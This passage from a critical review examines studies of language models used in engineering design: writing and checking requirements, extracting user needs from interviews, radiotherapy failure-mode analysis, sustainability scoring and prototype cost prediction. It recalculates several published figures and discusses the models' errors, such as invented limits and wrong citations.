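Sometimes the extra detail was useful. For transport to a war zone, the experts specified standard shipping containers, while Claude listed ships, cargo aircraft, trucks, trains and a heavy-lift helicopter. The researchers thought that such a list could prompt designers to consider vibration and shock early if they treated it as a suggestion. If they treated it as a requirement, they would have to design for a helicopter that the army might never use.

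These successes were sporadic, and the researchers didn't count them. They suggested general-purpose models might suit other tasks better, such as summarising documents, tidying wording and checking text against set criteria.

### Evidence from newer models

The three models in the Bulldog study are old. An earlier version of the work appeared at a conference in 2024, and the researchers acknowledged that newer models had replaced all three before the full paper came out. They still expected unsupported numbers and overspecification to be hard to eliminate, because a new or complex product has few close precedents in a model's training data. They thought early requirements might be slightly easier to fix. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models, so their prediction remains untested on the original task.

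The closest recent test of models as writers of requirements is about software security. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write security requirements for a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. The prompt contained seven security objectives, eight needs of people such as instructors and auditors, and a description of the system. Each requirement had to cite the objectives or needs it was based on.

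The models returned 84 requirements, which the researchers merged by hand into 27. Five security experts then rated each of the 27, giving 135 ratings on every question:

| Question | Share of ratings that were positive |
|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | 98.5% |
| Is it clear? | 87.4% |
| Is it complete? | 85.2% |
| Is it feasible? | 78.5% |
| Is it clear how to test it? | 44.4% |

An expert wanted to reject a requirement in only one of 135 cases. This looks far better than the Bulldog result, but the task was easier because security controls such as encryption and user authentication are standard and well documented, and the prompt supplied written needs. The ratings are also for the edited list, so they reflect the researchers' work as well as the models'.

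The editing may even have lowered the testability score. The models had proposed specific checks, such as protocol analysis, but the researchers replaced some with broad labels such as "config review". Most of the final requirements also contain no numerical limits, which avoids invented figures but can leave a tester unsure what counts as a pass.

One deletion is questionable too. The researchers removed an availability requirement written by the model Kimi K2.5 because none of the seven objectives covered it. But people can't train on a system that is down, so the objectives may have been incomplete. A reviewer should check whether the list of sources is complete before deleting a sensible item that has no source.

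Members of the Bulldog team later tested models as checkers, using the 13 space-station requirements described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 found a third of the faults in its median run. In *MARQ*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. Claude Opus 5 found 63% of the faults and GPT-5.6 Sol found 65%, but both still missed most of the incorrect requirements, which misstate a need, as an invented temperature limit might.

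The researchers then gave the models a checklist of rules drawn from expert reviewers' reasoning. Detection rose to 83% for Opus 5 and 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the median run neither model missed any incorrect requirement. For Opus 5, false alarms fell from 26% to 11% of the judgments where the experts saw no fault. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they rose from 34% to 41%, and more than half of the faults it reported were not faults. The gain could be smaller elsewhere, because the checklist and the answer key came from the same group of experts and the set had only 13 requirements. Even so, reviewers who use a model to find bad requirements would do well to write down what makes a requirement bad.

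### Interviews about an infant heart rate detector

More than one newborn in ten needs help breathing in the first minute after birth. Clinicians use the baby's heart rate to decide what to do, but the usual ways of measuring it are slow or inaccurate. With a stethoscope, they count the beats for six seconds and multiply by ten, so one miscounted beat changes the result by 10 beats a minute. A pulse oximeter, which measures blood flow with a sensor on the skin, can take a minute or longer. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signal, can take several minutes because staff must first attach sticky wet electrodes.

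*A framework for generative AI-driven extraction of clinical user needs* (Abdou, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a detector with dry electrodes that displays a baby's heart rate within 10 seconds of touching the baby. To find out what its users needed, a paediatrician on the team interviewed 29 people, mostly neonatologists (specialists in newborns) and general paediatricians. The interviews lasted 55 minutes on average and more than 26 hours in total. Software transcribed them, a graduate student removed identifying details, and the interviewer corrected the transcripts.

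The team then gave each transcript to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with eight tasks to do in sequence: summarise the interview, identify the speakers, work out their years of experience, report their view of the problem, report their view of the detector, list possible uses, add anything important the other tasks had missed, and state a final message. Afterwards, in the same long chat, the team asked about all the interviews together, including the number of participants, their specialties, their experience and where they mainly worked. They compared these answers with notes they had made by hand.

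GPT-4o at first counted 27 interviews and found all 29 only after the team pointed out the mistake. It got everyone's years of experience and main workplace right. It did worse on specialties:

| Specialty | Actual number | GPT-4o's number |
|---|---|---|
| Neonatologist | 12 | 8 |
| General paediatrician | 10 | 10 |
| Paediatric nurse | 3 | 2 |
| Obstetrician | 2 | 5 |
| Midwife | 1 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 | 3 |

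The study reports that GPT-4o put 10 of the 29 people in the wrong group. A reviewer who compared only the totals would have found five of these errors, because the others cancel out. Abdou and colleagues attribute the errors to the many roles that senior clinicians have held. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for each person's specialty without specifying the main one. The question about workplaces did ask for the primary one, and GPT-4o answered it correctly.

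The main needs were a fast and accurate reading, a quick start, ease of use and a battery that lasts up to a year. All 29 people agreed that current methods were inadequate. 76% preferred a standalone device, while 7% wanted a stethoscope attachment. Most also complained that wet electrodes slip on a newborn's delicate skin, so staff have to tape them down. The team had not expected this frustration to be so common.

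However, the reported checks cover the number of interviews and facts about the interviewees, but not the needs themselves. The study therefore can't show how often GPT-4o missed, distorted or invented a need, which is what a device maker would most want to know. The published comparison doesn't establish Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that language models can be reliable tools for extracting key insights from interviews.

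It is also unclear how much the interviews added. The team had already built early prototypes, and its questionnaire described the detector and most of the features that later appeared as needs. The researcher who had identified the problem conducted the interviews, and earlier participants referred some of the later ones, so their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only one person reviewed the extracted material, and the study didn't measure whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

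The later tests on 50 healthy newborns support the detector's speed and accuracy, but they don't replace the missing check on the needs. None of those babies required resuscitation, and speed and accuracy are only two of the needs.

### Extracted and invented requirements

The team could still fill that gap, because it has the transcripts. One neonatologist said that if the device took "more than a couple of seconds to turn on", they would probably use their existing equipment. If a model turned this into "The detector shall start within two seconds", a reviewer could find the sentence, see that it was one person's loose remark, and rewrite the requirement as a need for a quick start. The engineers could then work out a limit. There is no such sentence for Bulldog's −20 °C, so a reviewer would have to look for a deployment plan or a military standard, or ask someone who knows where the vehicle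 will go.

Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews in which staff at a cybersecurity company described their work and what they would like to automate. The model first extracted the requirements that staff had stated, then inferred unstated ones using a list of the company's software tools. For every item it also gave the relevant excerpt and its timestamp, which makes checking quicker.

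One of the researchers had read all the transcripts and listed the stated requirements, and experts at the company had confirmed the list. At the best of four settings, the model returned 22 requirements, of which 16 (73%) were correct, and it found every requirement on the researcher's list. The researchers traced four of the six errors to people merely mentioning that they did a task by hand, and the other two to people talking about a task that was already automated. At the worst setting, only 41% of the items were correct. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, so 73% is probably optimistic for a new set of interviews.

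They had no such list for the 104 inferred requirements, so they couldn't calculate how many were correct or how many the model had missed. Instead, two experts from the company judged whether each idea would save time. On average, the experts said yes to 75%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In about half of their comments, the experts complained of missing technical detail, and in about a sixth, they pointed out that the company's tools couldn't do what the model proposed.

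The 73% and the 75% measure different things. The 73% is the share of items that match what people said, which anyone with the transcripts can check. The 75% is based on two experts' opinions of ideas that nobody had tried, and two other experts might have given a different figure.

A transcript can show that a clinician asked for a battery that lasts a year, but not that the clinician was right to want one. It also contains only what people thought to mention. Checking whether the model missed anything takes longer than checking what it returned, because someone has to read the whole interview. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) points out that human analysts also overlook requirements in transcripts, and add others from their own knowledge that no one in the interview raised.

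Inferred requirements can still be useful, because they may cover needs that users haven't thought of. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend treating them as ideas to discuss in the next round of interviews. An engineer could do the same with Bulldog's two weeks without supplies, by asking the soldiers who would use the vehicle how long it has to run on its own and putting their answer in the design record in place of the model's.

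## Failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system

Reviewers can check an extracted user need against the interview transcript, but they have to judge whether a predicted failure mode could happen, because it may never have happened. Nair and colleagues describe a team that had to make 190 such judgments. The team used four language models to look for new risks in the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston.

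### The tool and the team

Before a patient has radiotherapy, staff draw outlines, or contours, around the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, then plan how the beams will deliver the dose. The RPA automates both jobs for clinics that are short of specialists, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. A user uploads the scan and a plan order containing the prescription, a radiation oncologist approves the order, and the RPA returns a finished plan. The clinic then recalculates the dose in its own planning system and runs its usual checks before treating the patient. The RPA is an AI product, but the language models had no part in planning treatment.

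The team consisted of three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the RPA. Nair and colleagues don't mention an oncologist or a radiation therapist (who positions patients and runs the treatment machine), which is a little unusual. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians took part in 75% of 62 studies, and therapists or dosimetrists (treatment planners) in 71%.

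Each team member chose one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning or OpenAI's oss-120B. All four are well behind the best current models. One member gave the model the RPA's user manual and workflow guides, while others told it to focus on particular risks, such as errors in neural networks or data handling. Every member questioned the model over several rounds and asked it to score each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability.

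The team left the prompts unstandardised to get as many ideas as possible, so nobody can tell which model or prompt worked best. The models' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the experts who kept steering them. A second team brainstorming without models might have found some of the same risks.

### From 190 candidates to 79

The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team removed 44 as not meaningful or not relevant and another 67 as duplicates, which left 79. Every exclusion required consensus.

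"Not meaningful" covered items that were too vague to act on or that described implausible situations. "Not relevant" covered processes outside the RPA's workflow. The study gives four of the 44 removed items as examples:

| Removed failure mode | Team's reason | Was the removal sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions | Not meaningful | Doubtful: it could cause the highest-ranked risks |
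| Plan export to an incompatible version of the clinic's planning system | Not meaningful | Depends on which versions clinics use |
| AI run on an unsupported type of scan, such as MRI | Not relevant | Probably, if the RPA rejects such scans |
| Incorrect combination of models selected | Not relevant | Probably, if users never choose the models |

"Hesitation to raise concerns" is too vague to score because it doesn't specify who hesitates, about what, or at which step. A reviewer can often fix a vague item by rewriting it, and in this case there was evidence to draw on. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) deleted ten slices of a tumour contour, then asked physicists to upload and approve the contours in the RPA. In the final round of the test, no physicist caught the gap. Several said they did not feel comfortable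 questioning the RPA's output or the physicians' judgment, because contouring was not their job.

A usable version of the deleted item might therefore read, "A physicist doubts a tumour contour but approves it, because contours are the oncologist's responsibility." Alternatively, the team could have kept hesitation as a cause under one of the three failure modes about unclear responsibility, which ranked as the highest risks. Two of the people who ran the 2023 test also worked on the new study.

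The export problem is harder to judge from outside. A clinic loses time if its system refuses a file, but a patient could get the wrong dose if the system misreads part of it. Recalculating the dose might reveal the mistake. The team may have known that every clinic had a compatible version, but the next software update could change that, so the design record should include both the deletion and the reason for it.

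Users of the RPA later said that it was good at flagging incompatible inputs, which supports removing the failure mode for MRI scans. But Hindmarsh and colleagues note that the usual advice in radiotherapy is to analyse risks as if no checks existed. A team following this advice would keep the failure mode and list the automatic rejection as its remedy.

### Suggestions that developers would have dropped

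A related study of the RPA gives more direct evidence that pruning can lose useful items. In *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*, Court, Smit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the RPA's manuals and still frames from its training videos. The model suggested 26 changes to the user interface. Five developers agreed on a score for each, from 0 (no usability problem) to 4 (a catastrophe), and gave none more than 2.

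The developers then showed the suggestions to 13 current and potential users: eleven physicists, an oncologist and an engineer. The three suggestions that received the most scores of 3 or 4 were a log of uploads that users could view or download (five users), a way to reopen a request (four), and having the RPA block a plan until it had passed certain checks (five). The developers had given all three a 0. If they had deleted the suggestions they scored 0 before the meeting, the users would not have seen these three.

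No suggestion had the support of a majority of users, and the developers were partly right about the logs, which already existed and were available to users on request. The case for more blocking checks is stronger. The developers thought the RPA had enough, but users wanted a warning when someone misplaces a reference point on the scan. This point can set the boundary of the treatment field, and its misplacement was already on the list of hazards for the 2023 test. After the meeting, the RPA team added seven items to its log of possible changes.

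### The ten highest-ranked risks

The experts scored the 79 remaining failure modes of the RPA by consensus. Their ten highest risk priority numbers (RPNs) were:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance step bypassed | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
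| AI output biased for specific ethnic groups | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| User permissions misconfigured | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| Non-oncologists accept a prescription | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| Software struggles with complex anatomy | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| Procedures or training not fully understood | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |
| Clinic imports an older draft of the plan | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 |
| Structure misinterpreted because names differ | 5 | 2 | 7 | 70 |

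In the highest-ranked failure mode, a user assumes that the automated system has already done all the necessary checks and skips the manual ones. The RPA does run some checks, but they only flag possible errors. The experts rated the result as serious (8), fairly likely (5) and very hard to detect (9), so the RPN is 8 × 5 × 9 = 360.

The top item is closer to a new cause of a known failure than to a new failure. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), an earlier analysis of the RPA, had already given an RPN of 300 to the lack of a comprehensive plan review by a physician. A later analysis listed physicists omitting necessary checks as a failure. Nair and colleagues argue that those physicists trusted the automated plan too much, while the top item comes from confusion over who does what. The distinction matters if it leads to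 different remedies. Overreliance might call for training on the RPA's limits, and unclear roles for a named person who must sign off. But the top item also starts with someone who trusts the automated system.

Some duplicates may also remain after the pruning. "Responsibility silently deferred to others" and "No one designated to validate contours" could describe the same event in a clinic. Misconfigured permissions could be what allows a non-oncologist to accept a prescription, and those two items have identical scores. Merging each pair would leave eight risks in the table.

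Of the 79 failure modes, 40 were software errors and 19 were operator errors. Yet six of the top ten were operator errors, and only one, the biased output, was a software error. Many of the failure modes that the models listed were therefore ones the experts considered minor.

Only the three risks about responsibility exceeded 125, the limit above which the RPA team had previously taken action. That limit came from *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021), which found 290 failure modes without language models, 21 of them above the limit. The limit is a convention, and a small change in the scores can move a risk across it. For example, the experts gave "Procedures or training not fully understood" a detectability of 1, meaning that almost every such failure would be detected. A score of 2 would raise its RPN to 9 × 8 × 2 = 144. If every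 detectability score in the table were one point higher, seven risks would exceed the limit.

Other teams have used different RPN cut-offs, ranging from 20 to 300 in the studies collected by Hindmarsh and colleagues. Many of those studies also flagged any failure above a certain severity. One combined an RPN limit of 125 with a rule that any severity above 6 counts as high risk. Under that rule, misconfigured permissions, non-oncologists accepting prescriptions, complex anatomy and misunderstood training would have counted as high risk along with the top three failures.

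### Scores from the models and the experts

The models had scored the same 79 failure modes, and the experts did not consult those scores during their discussions. Members had probably seen some of the scores earlier, when they prompted the models, but the experts' and models' averages are so far apart that this can't have influenced the experts much.

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
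| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

On the radiotherapy scale that both the models and the experts used, a severity of 4 is a minor dose error, while a 7 could mean serious side effects or a tumour that gets too little radiation. A detectability of 3 means that about one failure in 200 goes unnoticed, and a 5 means about one in 50. The models rated severity 1.8 times as high as the experts did and detectability 1.9 times as high, so their ratings imply worse harm and weaker checks. They rated occurrence 0.85 times as high. The product of these three ratios is 2.9, close to the actual threefold gap between the mean RPNs.

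Part of the gap exists because the team merged duplicate failure modes by keeping the version with the higher RPN. If one model gave a failure 60 and another gave it 160, for example, the team would record 160, although the average is 110. This is a cautious rule for a safety analysis, but it raises the models' mean in a comparison with experts who scored each failure once.

The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose 67 of the 79 failure modes had typical scores and one duplicate each, and every discarded RPN was close to zero. Averaging each pair would then lower the models' mean from 110 to about 63, still well above 36.

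The models also ranked the risks differently from people, so dividing all the models' scores by three wouldn't correct them. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of risks that the models and people put in the same order, was 0.53. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, but chance alone would give 0.5. A team with time to address only ten risks would probably have picked a very different ten using the models' scores than using people's.

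### Were the experts right?

The models may have scored too high because they didn't know which checks a clinic performs, and the experts may have scored too low because several had helped build the tool. The study can't settle this, since nobody has measured how often the 79 failures occur or how often staff catch them.

Tests with planted errors suggest that experts can overestimate how often errors will be caught. In the 2023 hazard test by Nealon and colleagues, one error was a plan order that listed the wrong lymph nodes for treatment. Experts had given it a detectability score of 2, which means about one in 500 such errors should go unnoticed, but two of the four trainee oncologists who reviewed the orders missed it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the score covers every check before treatment and the test covered only one. But if half of such errors got past this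 check, later checks would have to catch 99.6% of them to justify the score. After the developers rearranged the form, five new trainees caught every error.

That study's hazard table also contains simpler mistakes. The misplaced reference point has scores of 6, 4 and 5, which multiply to 120, but its published RPN is 150, which wrongly puts it above the limit of 125. The missing contour slices have scores of 4, 3 and 5, but their published RPN is 120 instead of 60. People compiled this table, so RPNs are worth recalculating whether a person or an AI produced them.

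Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested a prototype of a future RPA on prostate cancer. Five physicists reviewed 20 plans, some with a wrong prescription or margin. The margin is a rim of a few millimetres around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. Most of the physicists noticed the wrong prescriptions. Two didn't check the margins at all and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but wrongly flagged 6, 11 and 14, respectively, of the 16 plans with correct margins. A clinic would soon learn to ignore a reviewer who raises that many false alarms.

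Clinics can also check expert scores against their own records. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, use errors that staff look for twice, once before treatment and again during its first week. Let N₀ be the unknown number of errors and c the share that a single check catches. The first check catches N₁ errors and the second catches N₂ of those that remain:

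N₁ = N₀ × c

N₂ = (N₀ − N₁) × c

Solving these gives c = 1 − N₂ / N₁ and N₀ = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂). At their clinic, the first check caught 8 dose calculation errors in 2,358 charts, and the second caught 2. Each check therefore caught about 1 − 2/8 = 75% of the errors, and the total number of errors was about 64/6, or 11. About 0.5% of plans had an error, and the two checks together would miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the errors.

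A panel of experts published consensus scores, which implied that such errors occur in 0.15% of plans and that 2% of the errors go unnoticed. Both figures were about a third of what the clinic observed. Kim and colleagues considered the difference in occurrence real, but with only ten recorded errors, the difference in detection could be due to chance. The method also assumes that the two checks are equally good at catching errors. It would still give the RPA team better evidence than a second opinion once enough clinics had recorded what their checks caught.

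None of this shows that the models' scores are better than the experts'. The models and the experts could both be wrong about an individual failure mode.

### Feedback from South Africa

The team showed its ten highest-ranked risks to two groups of RPA users in South Africa. Both groups accepted that staff could skip checks or leave them to someone else, but said this was less likely under their own routines, in which physicists check the plans and oncologists do a final review. Both also warned that people could become complacent if nobody was clearly responsible and they believed that "the RPA has already checked everything".

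They thought wrong permissions were unlikely to cause problems because roles in the RPA are well defined. They had seen the software struggle with complex cases, including some head and neck cancers, and thought that a lack of local training data could cause contour errors, but they expected reviewers to catch these. They saw little risk from misunderstood names and training because most of their staff were proficient in English, which may not be true of clinics elsewhere. They also worried about accidentally exporting the wrong plan, which is similar to a failure that the experts had ranked ninth.

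This feedback makes several of the risks more credible, though the users were not entirely independent. Some of the study's authors work at a hospital and a university in South Africa that appear to be the centres where these groups work. The users also saw only ten failure modes, so they could not object to the 44 deletions or point out that one of the other 69 risks was more serious than the experts thought.

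Users at other hospitals might well disagree with them. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) had eight European centres score the same hypothetical system, and the risk scores varied substantially. On average, the centres rated the final manual review as the riskiest step, just ahead of automatic contouring. Their main concern about the review was that staff might not look at the plan properly, which closely resembles the top-ranked failure for the RPA.

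### What the study could not measure

Nair and colleagues set out to find new risks, so they didn't measure how many real hazards the models missed. They could have partly checked this by counting how many of the 290 failure modes from the earlier analysis the models found again, but they removed these repeats without reporting how many there were. A count of 250 would give a team some confidence in using the models to catch hazards that people miss, while a count of 30 would mean the models had missed most of the known hazards. Even a high count could be misleading, because the earlier results were public and could have been in the models' training data.

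Incident reports offer another way to measure omissions, because investigators have already worked out what went wrong. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (2026), Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues asked four models to find the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents and scored their recall, the share of the known causes they found. This tests whether a model can explain an incident after it has happened, which is probably easier than predicting one.

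The study doesn't report any time savings either. The 2021 analysis took twenty 90-minute meetings, or 30 hours for each person who attended all of them. The models may have shortened the brainstorming, but the team still had to prompt them, sort 190 items and agree on scores for 79. It is also not known whether the new list made the RPA safer. After the 2021 analysis, the developers changed the interface and the training, and the experts' mean RPN fell from 56.3 to 33.7. Nair and colleagues leave that step to future work.

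### A second test in radiotherapy

*An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes i-SART, a toolkit that started from failure modes people had already written. It combines a searchable database, a form for submitting new failure modes and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The database draws on ten risk analyses from different hospitals. Software looked for duplicates and experts reviewed the results, reducing 728 entries to 419.

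The database shows users only how severe each failure is. The developers left out occurrence and detectability because the hospitals' figures were too sparse and inconsistent to compare. A team that uses i-SART therefore has to estimate both for its own clinic, which is sensible because both depend heavily on local checks.

The chatbot suggests remedies for a failure mode and describes similar incidents. Its developers gave it safety guidelines and incident reports, and instructed it to rely on one guideline above all. They examined its answers to seven questions in detail. All seven were only partly correct and contained made-up material, mostly guideline section references and incident details.

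One question was how to make sure staff report that a patient has a pacemaker. The chatbot proposed standard intake forms, a checklist, an alert in the medical record, better communication and training. These suggestions are reasonable, but the chatbot cited the wrong sections of the guideline and attributed details to the guideline that aren't in it. A reviewer who judged only the advice would approve the answer. If the answer went into a design record with its citations, the record would seem traceable, but an engineer who looked up the source would not find the advice there.

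The 51 radiotherapy professionals who answered a survey rated the chatbot's effectiveness at a median of 4 out of 5. This rating is compatible with the seven faulty answers, because people can find a chatbot useful without looking up its references. Several respondents asked for easier ways to check the references. The study didn't measure whether i-SART saves time or helps staff catch more errors.

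During the trial, users submitted 14 failure modes of their own, and several were missing from the database even though it drew on ten analyses. One was booking a patient for external radiotherapy on the same day as brachytherapy, which places a radioactive source inside the body.

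## Models that score thermometers, eyeglasses and display monitors

The radiotherapy team and the models scored the same 79 failure modes on the same scales, so the team could tell that the models' risk scores were about three times as high as its own. Many comparisons between models and people lack that common basis. In *An AI-Based Framework for Assessing Sustainability Conflicts in Medical Device Development*, Chakrabarti (2025) scored thermometers first by hand and then with software, but the two results differ in the number of effects, the arithmetic and possibly the thermometer.

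### Two thermometers scored by hand

Chakrabarti was looking for design decisions that help in one respect and do harm in another. The method follows a product from raw materials to disposal and assigns each effect to one of three pillars: environmental, economic or social. An effect has a high (0.75), medium (0.5) or low (0.25) impact. Each impact is multiplied by the weight of its pillar, and the results go into a ratio:

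R = N / (P + N)

P is the total for the good effects and N the total for the bad ones. The ratio R is 0 if every listed effect is good and 1 if every one is bad, so lower is better.

Chakrabarti listed 18 effects for a mercury thermometer and 21 for a digital one, then added up the impacts without any weights:

Mercury: R = 5.0 / (5.75 + 5.0) = 0.465

Digital: R = 4.25 / (7.25 + 4.25) = 0.370

The paper gives 0.378 for the digital thermometer because it uses a P of 7.0, but the 13 listed values add up to 7.25. This error doesn't affect the order.

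A more serious problem is that the mercury thermometer's list may be missing an environmental harm. It has two environmental benefits and no environmental harms, although mercury is toxic and escapes when the glass breaks. The digital thermometer's list has five environmental harms. Poisoning may be among the mercury thermometer's three social harms, but a reviewer can't check because the tables show only a code, a pillar and a number for each effect. Adding one high-impact harm would raise the mercury ratio to 5.75 / 11.5 = 0.500.

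### The automated score

For the automated version, an OpenAI model sorted the sentences of a product document into five stages of the product's life. Keyword rules, not the model, then classified each sentence's effect as good or bad and assigned its size and pillar. This process identified eight effects for "the thermometer", but the paper doesn't specify which thermometer. The published result is R = 0.75 / (1.375 + 0.75) = 0.353.

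That looks close to the digital thermometer's 0.370, but the eight impacts add up to 2.5 for the good effects and 1.75 for the bad ones, which would make R 0.412. The published totals match exactly with weights of 0.5 for the environmental pillar, 0.75 for the social pillar and 0.25 for the economic pillar. Chakrabarti doesn't state any weights, and other combinations would also fit, but these are round numbers. The table applies them to all three lists.

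| | Effects | R without weights | R with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer, by hand | 18 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| Digital thermometer, by hand | 21 | 0.370 | 0.457 |
| "The thermometer", automated | 8 | 0.412 | 0.353 |

With the weights applied, the mercury thermometer scores slightly better, mainly because most of the digital thermometer's benefits are economic and have low weights. Adding the one environmental harm to the mercury list would raise its weighted ratio to 0.487 and put the digital thermometer ahead again. The choice therefore depends on unstated weights and on an effect that may be missing from the mercury list.

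Chakrabarti concludes that the approach improves consistency and reduces subjective bias, but the paper doesn't report the repeated runs and second assessor needed to show this. A basic check would be to run both thermometers through the software with the same weights and count how many of the 18 and 21 effects it finds.

### Eyeglasses at three list lengths

In another version of the method, a language model identified the conflicts itself. Chakrabarti used this version to compare metal-framed glasses with glass lenses to plastic-framed glasses with plastic lenses. The model produced 25 entries for each pair, which Chakrabarti condensed to 15 and then to 5.

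| | 5 entries | 15 entries | 25 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, metal and glass | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.436 |
| R, plastic | 0.591 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Gap | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.039 |

The plastic pair does worse at all three lengths. This is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be, because the shorter lists come from the longest one.

The length of the list also affects the ratio more than the choice of glasses does. The metal pair's ratio differs by 0.092 between 5 and 25 entries, while the largest gap between the two pairs is 0.063. A team that scored the metal pair from 5 entries and the plastic pair from 25 would choose plastic.

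The gap at 15 entries is especially easy to reverse. Fifteen medium effects would have a total impact of 7.5. With that total, raising one of the metal pair's harms from medium to high would increase the pair's ratio from 0.465 to 0.482, enough to change the order. The model also calculated the ratios, and the paper doesn't list the entries, so readers can't recalculate them as they can for the thermometers.

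### Display monitors and two experts

Chakrabarti had no independent result to compare the eyeglasses ranking with. In *An Interactive Multi-Agent System for Evaluation of New Product Concepts*, Xuan, Ai and Lee (2026) could compare their system's ratings with those of two people from a display manufacturer who rated the same concepts.

Eight agents, all running on GPT-4.1, rated three concepts for professional monitors from 1 to 10 on technical viability, patentability, resource requirement, value proposition, market potential and market opportunity. The agents had roles such as patent expert, R&D engineer, customer advocate and risk manager. For each criterion, a coordinator opened the discussion. The other agents then searched sources such as Google Patents or Reddit, proposed ratings, and challenged or supported earlier ones until they agreed.

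GPT-4V had left most of the syringe Pugh chart blank for lack of information. These agents filled in every cell, but gave all three monitors 9.0 for market opportunity and 7.0 for resource requirement. The researchers then trained the model further on reviews of 382 monitors from Rtings.com and repeated the evaluation.

| Concept | Intended users | Total before training | Total after training | Experts' total |
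|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelMaster | Photographers, graphic designers | 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| PrecisionCAD | Engineers, product designers | 45.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| DepthView 3D | 3D artists, animators | 44.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 |

(The paper prints 38.5 for DepthView 3D after training, but its six ratings add up to 37.5.)

The retrained system ranked the monitors in the same order as the experts, who hadn't seen its ratings. Eight of its 18 ratings were identical to theirs and the other ten were half a point lower. The average difference fell from 0.89 points before training to 0.28 after.

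This is close agreement, but three concepts can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match the experts' one time in six. Also, only one product development manager rated the technical criteria, and only one marketing director rated the market criteria. A second manager might have differed from the first by more than half a point. Edwards and colleagues checked their sketch judges more strictly, using methods that included equivalence testing, which measures whether a difference is reliably smaller than a margin set in advance. Equivalence testing would need more than three concepts.

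It is also unclear what the model learned from the reviews. The reviews cover qualities of finished monitors, such as brightness and response time, but not patents or market size. The training may only have taught the model to give lower and more varied ratings. The experts could also be wrong, since nobody has reported building or selling these monitors.

A reviewer could still use the record of the discussion. In one case, the market analyst rated DepthView 3D highly because the industry was growing, but lowered the rating after the risk manager found that the growth was in consumer entertainment rather than professional work. A reviewer can check a claim like that more easily than a score of 6.5 with no explanation. Xuan and colleagues also found that agents often relied on old training data instead of searching unless the prompt specified a time frame, so a reviewer should check the dates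 of the evidence.

### Predictions compared with real prototypes

*Predictive Prototyping* used 12 designs that people had already built, with records of their cost and performance. The designs ranged from a $14 robot to a $4,489 drone and included a $310 emergency ventilator. Thirty people who worked in design or engineering, with an average of 5.2 years of experience, saw a picture and a description of each design and estimated its cost and one performance figure, such as a lamp's brightness or a go-kart's top speed.

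GPT-4o did the same task 30 times on its own and 30 times with a database of projects from Instructables, a website where people post building instructions. The table shows the average errors as percentages of the true values.

| | Cost, single answers | Cost, 30 combined | Performance, single answers | Performance, 30 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the database | 20% | 12% | 33% | 22% |
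| GPT-4o alone | 58% | 45% | 109% | 86% |
| People | 194% | 85% | 385% | 211% |

The model did better than the people on both tasks, even without the database. With the database, it was more accurate than both the people and the model without it on 11 of the 12 designs for cost, and on 11 of the 12 for performance.

The comparison favours the model when it has the database, because the people couldn't look up similar projects. Some of the test designs also came from online collections. If the researchers didn't remove them from the database, the model could have looked up the answers instead of predicting them. Comparing people with GPT-4o alone is fairer, though its training data may also have included some of the designs.

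The people's averages were also skewed because some of them mistook a $43 home-made model rocket for a real space rocket. If 29 people guess $50 and one guesses $50,000, the average is $1,715 but the median is still $50. A team that pools human estimates would do better to use the median or let people discuss the design first.

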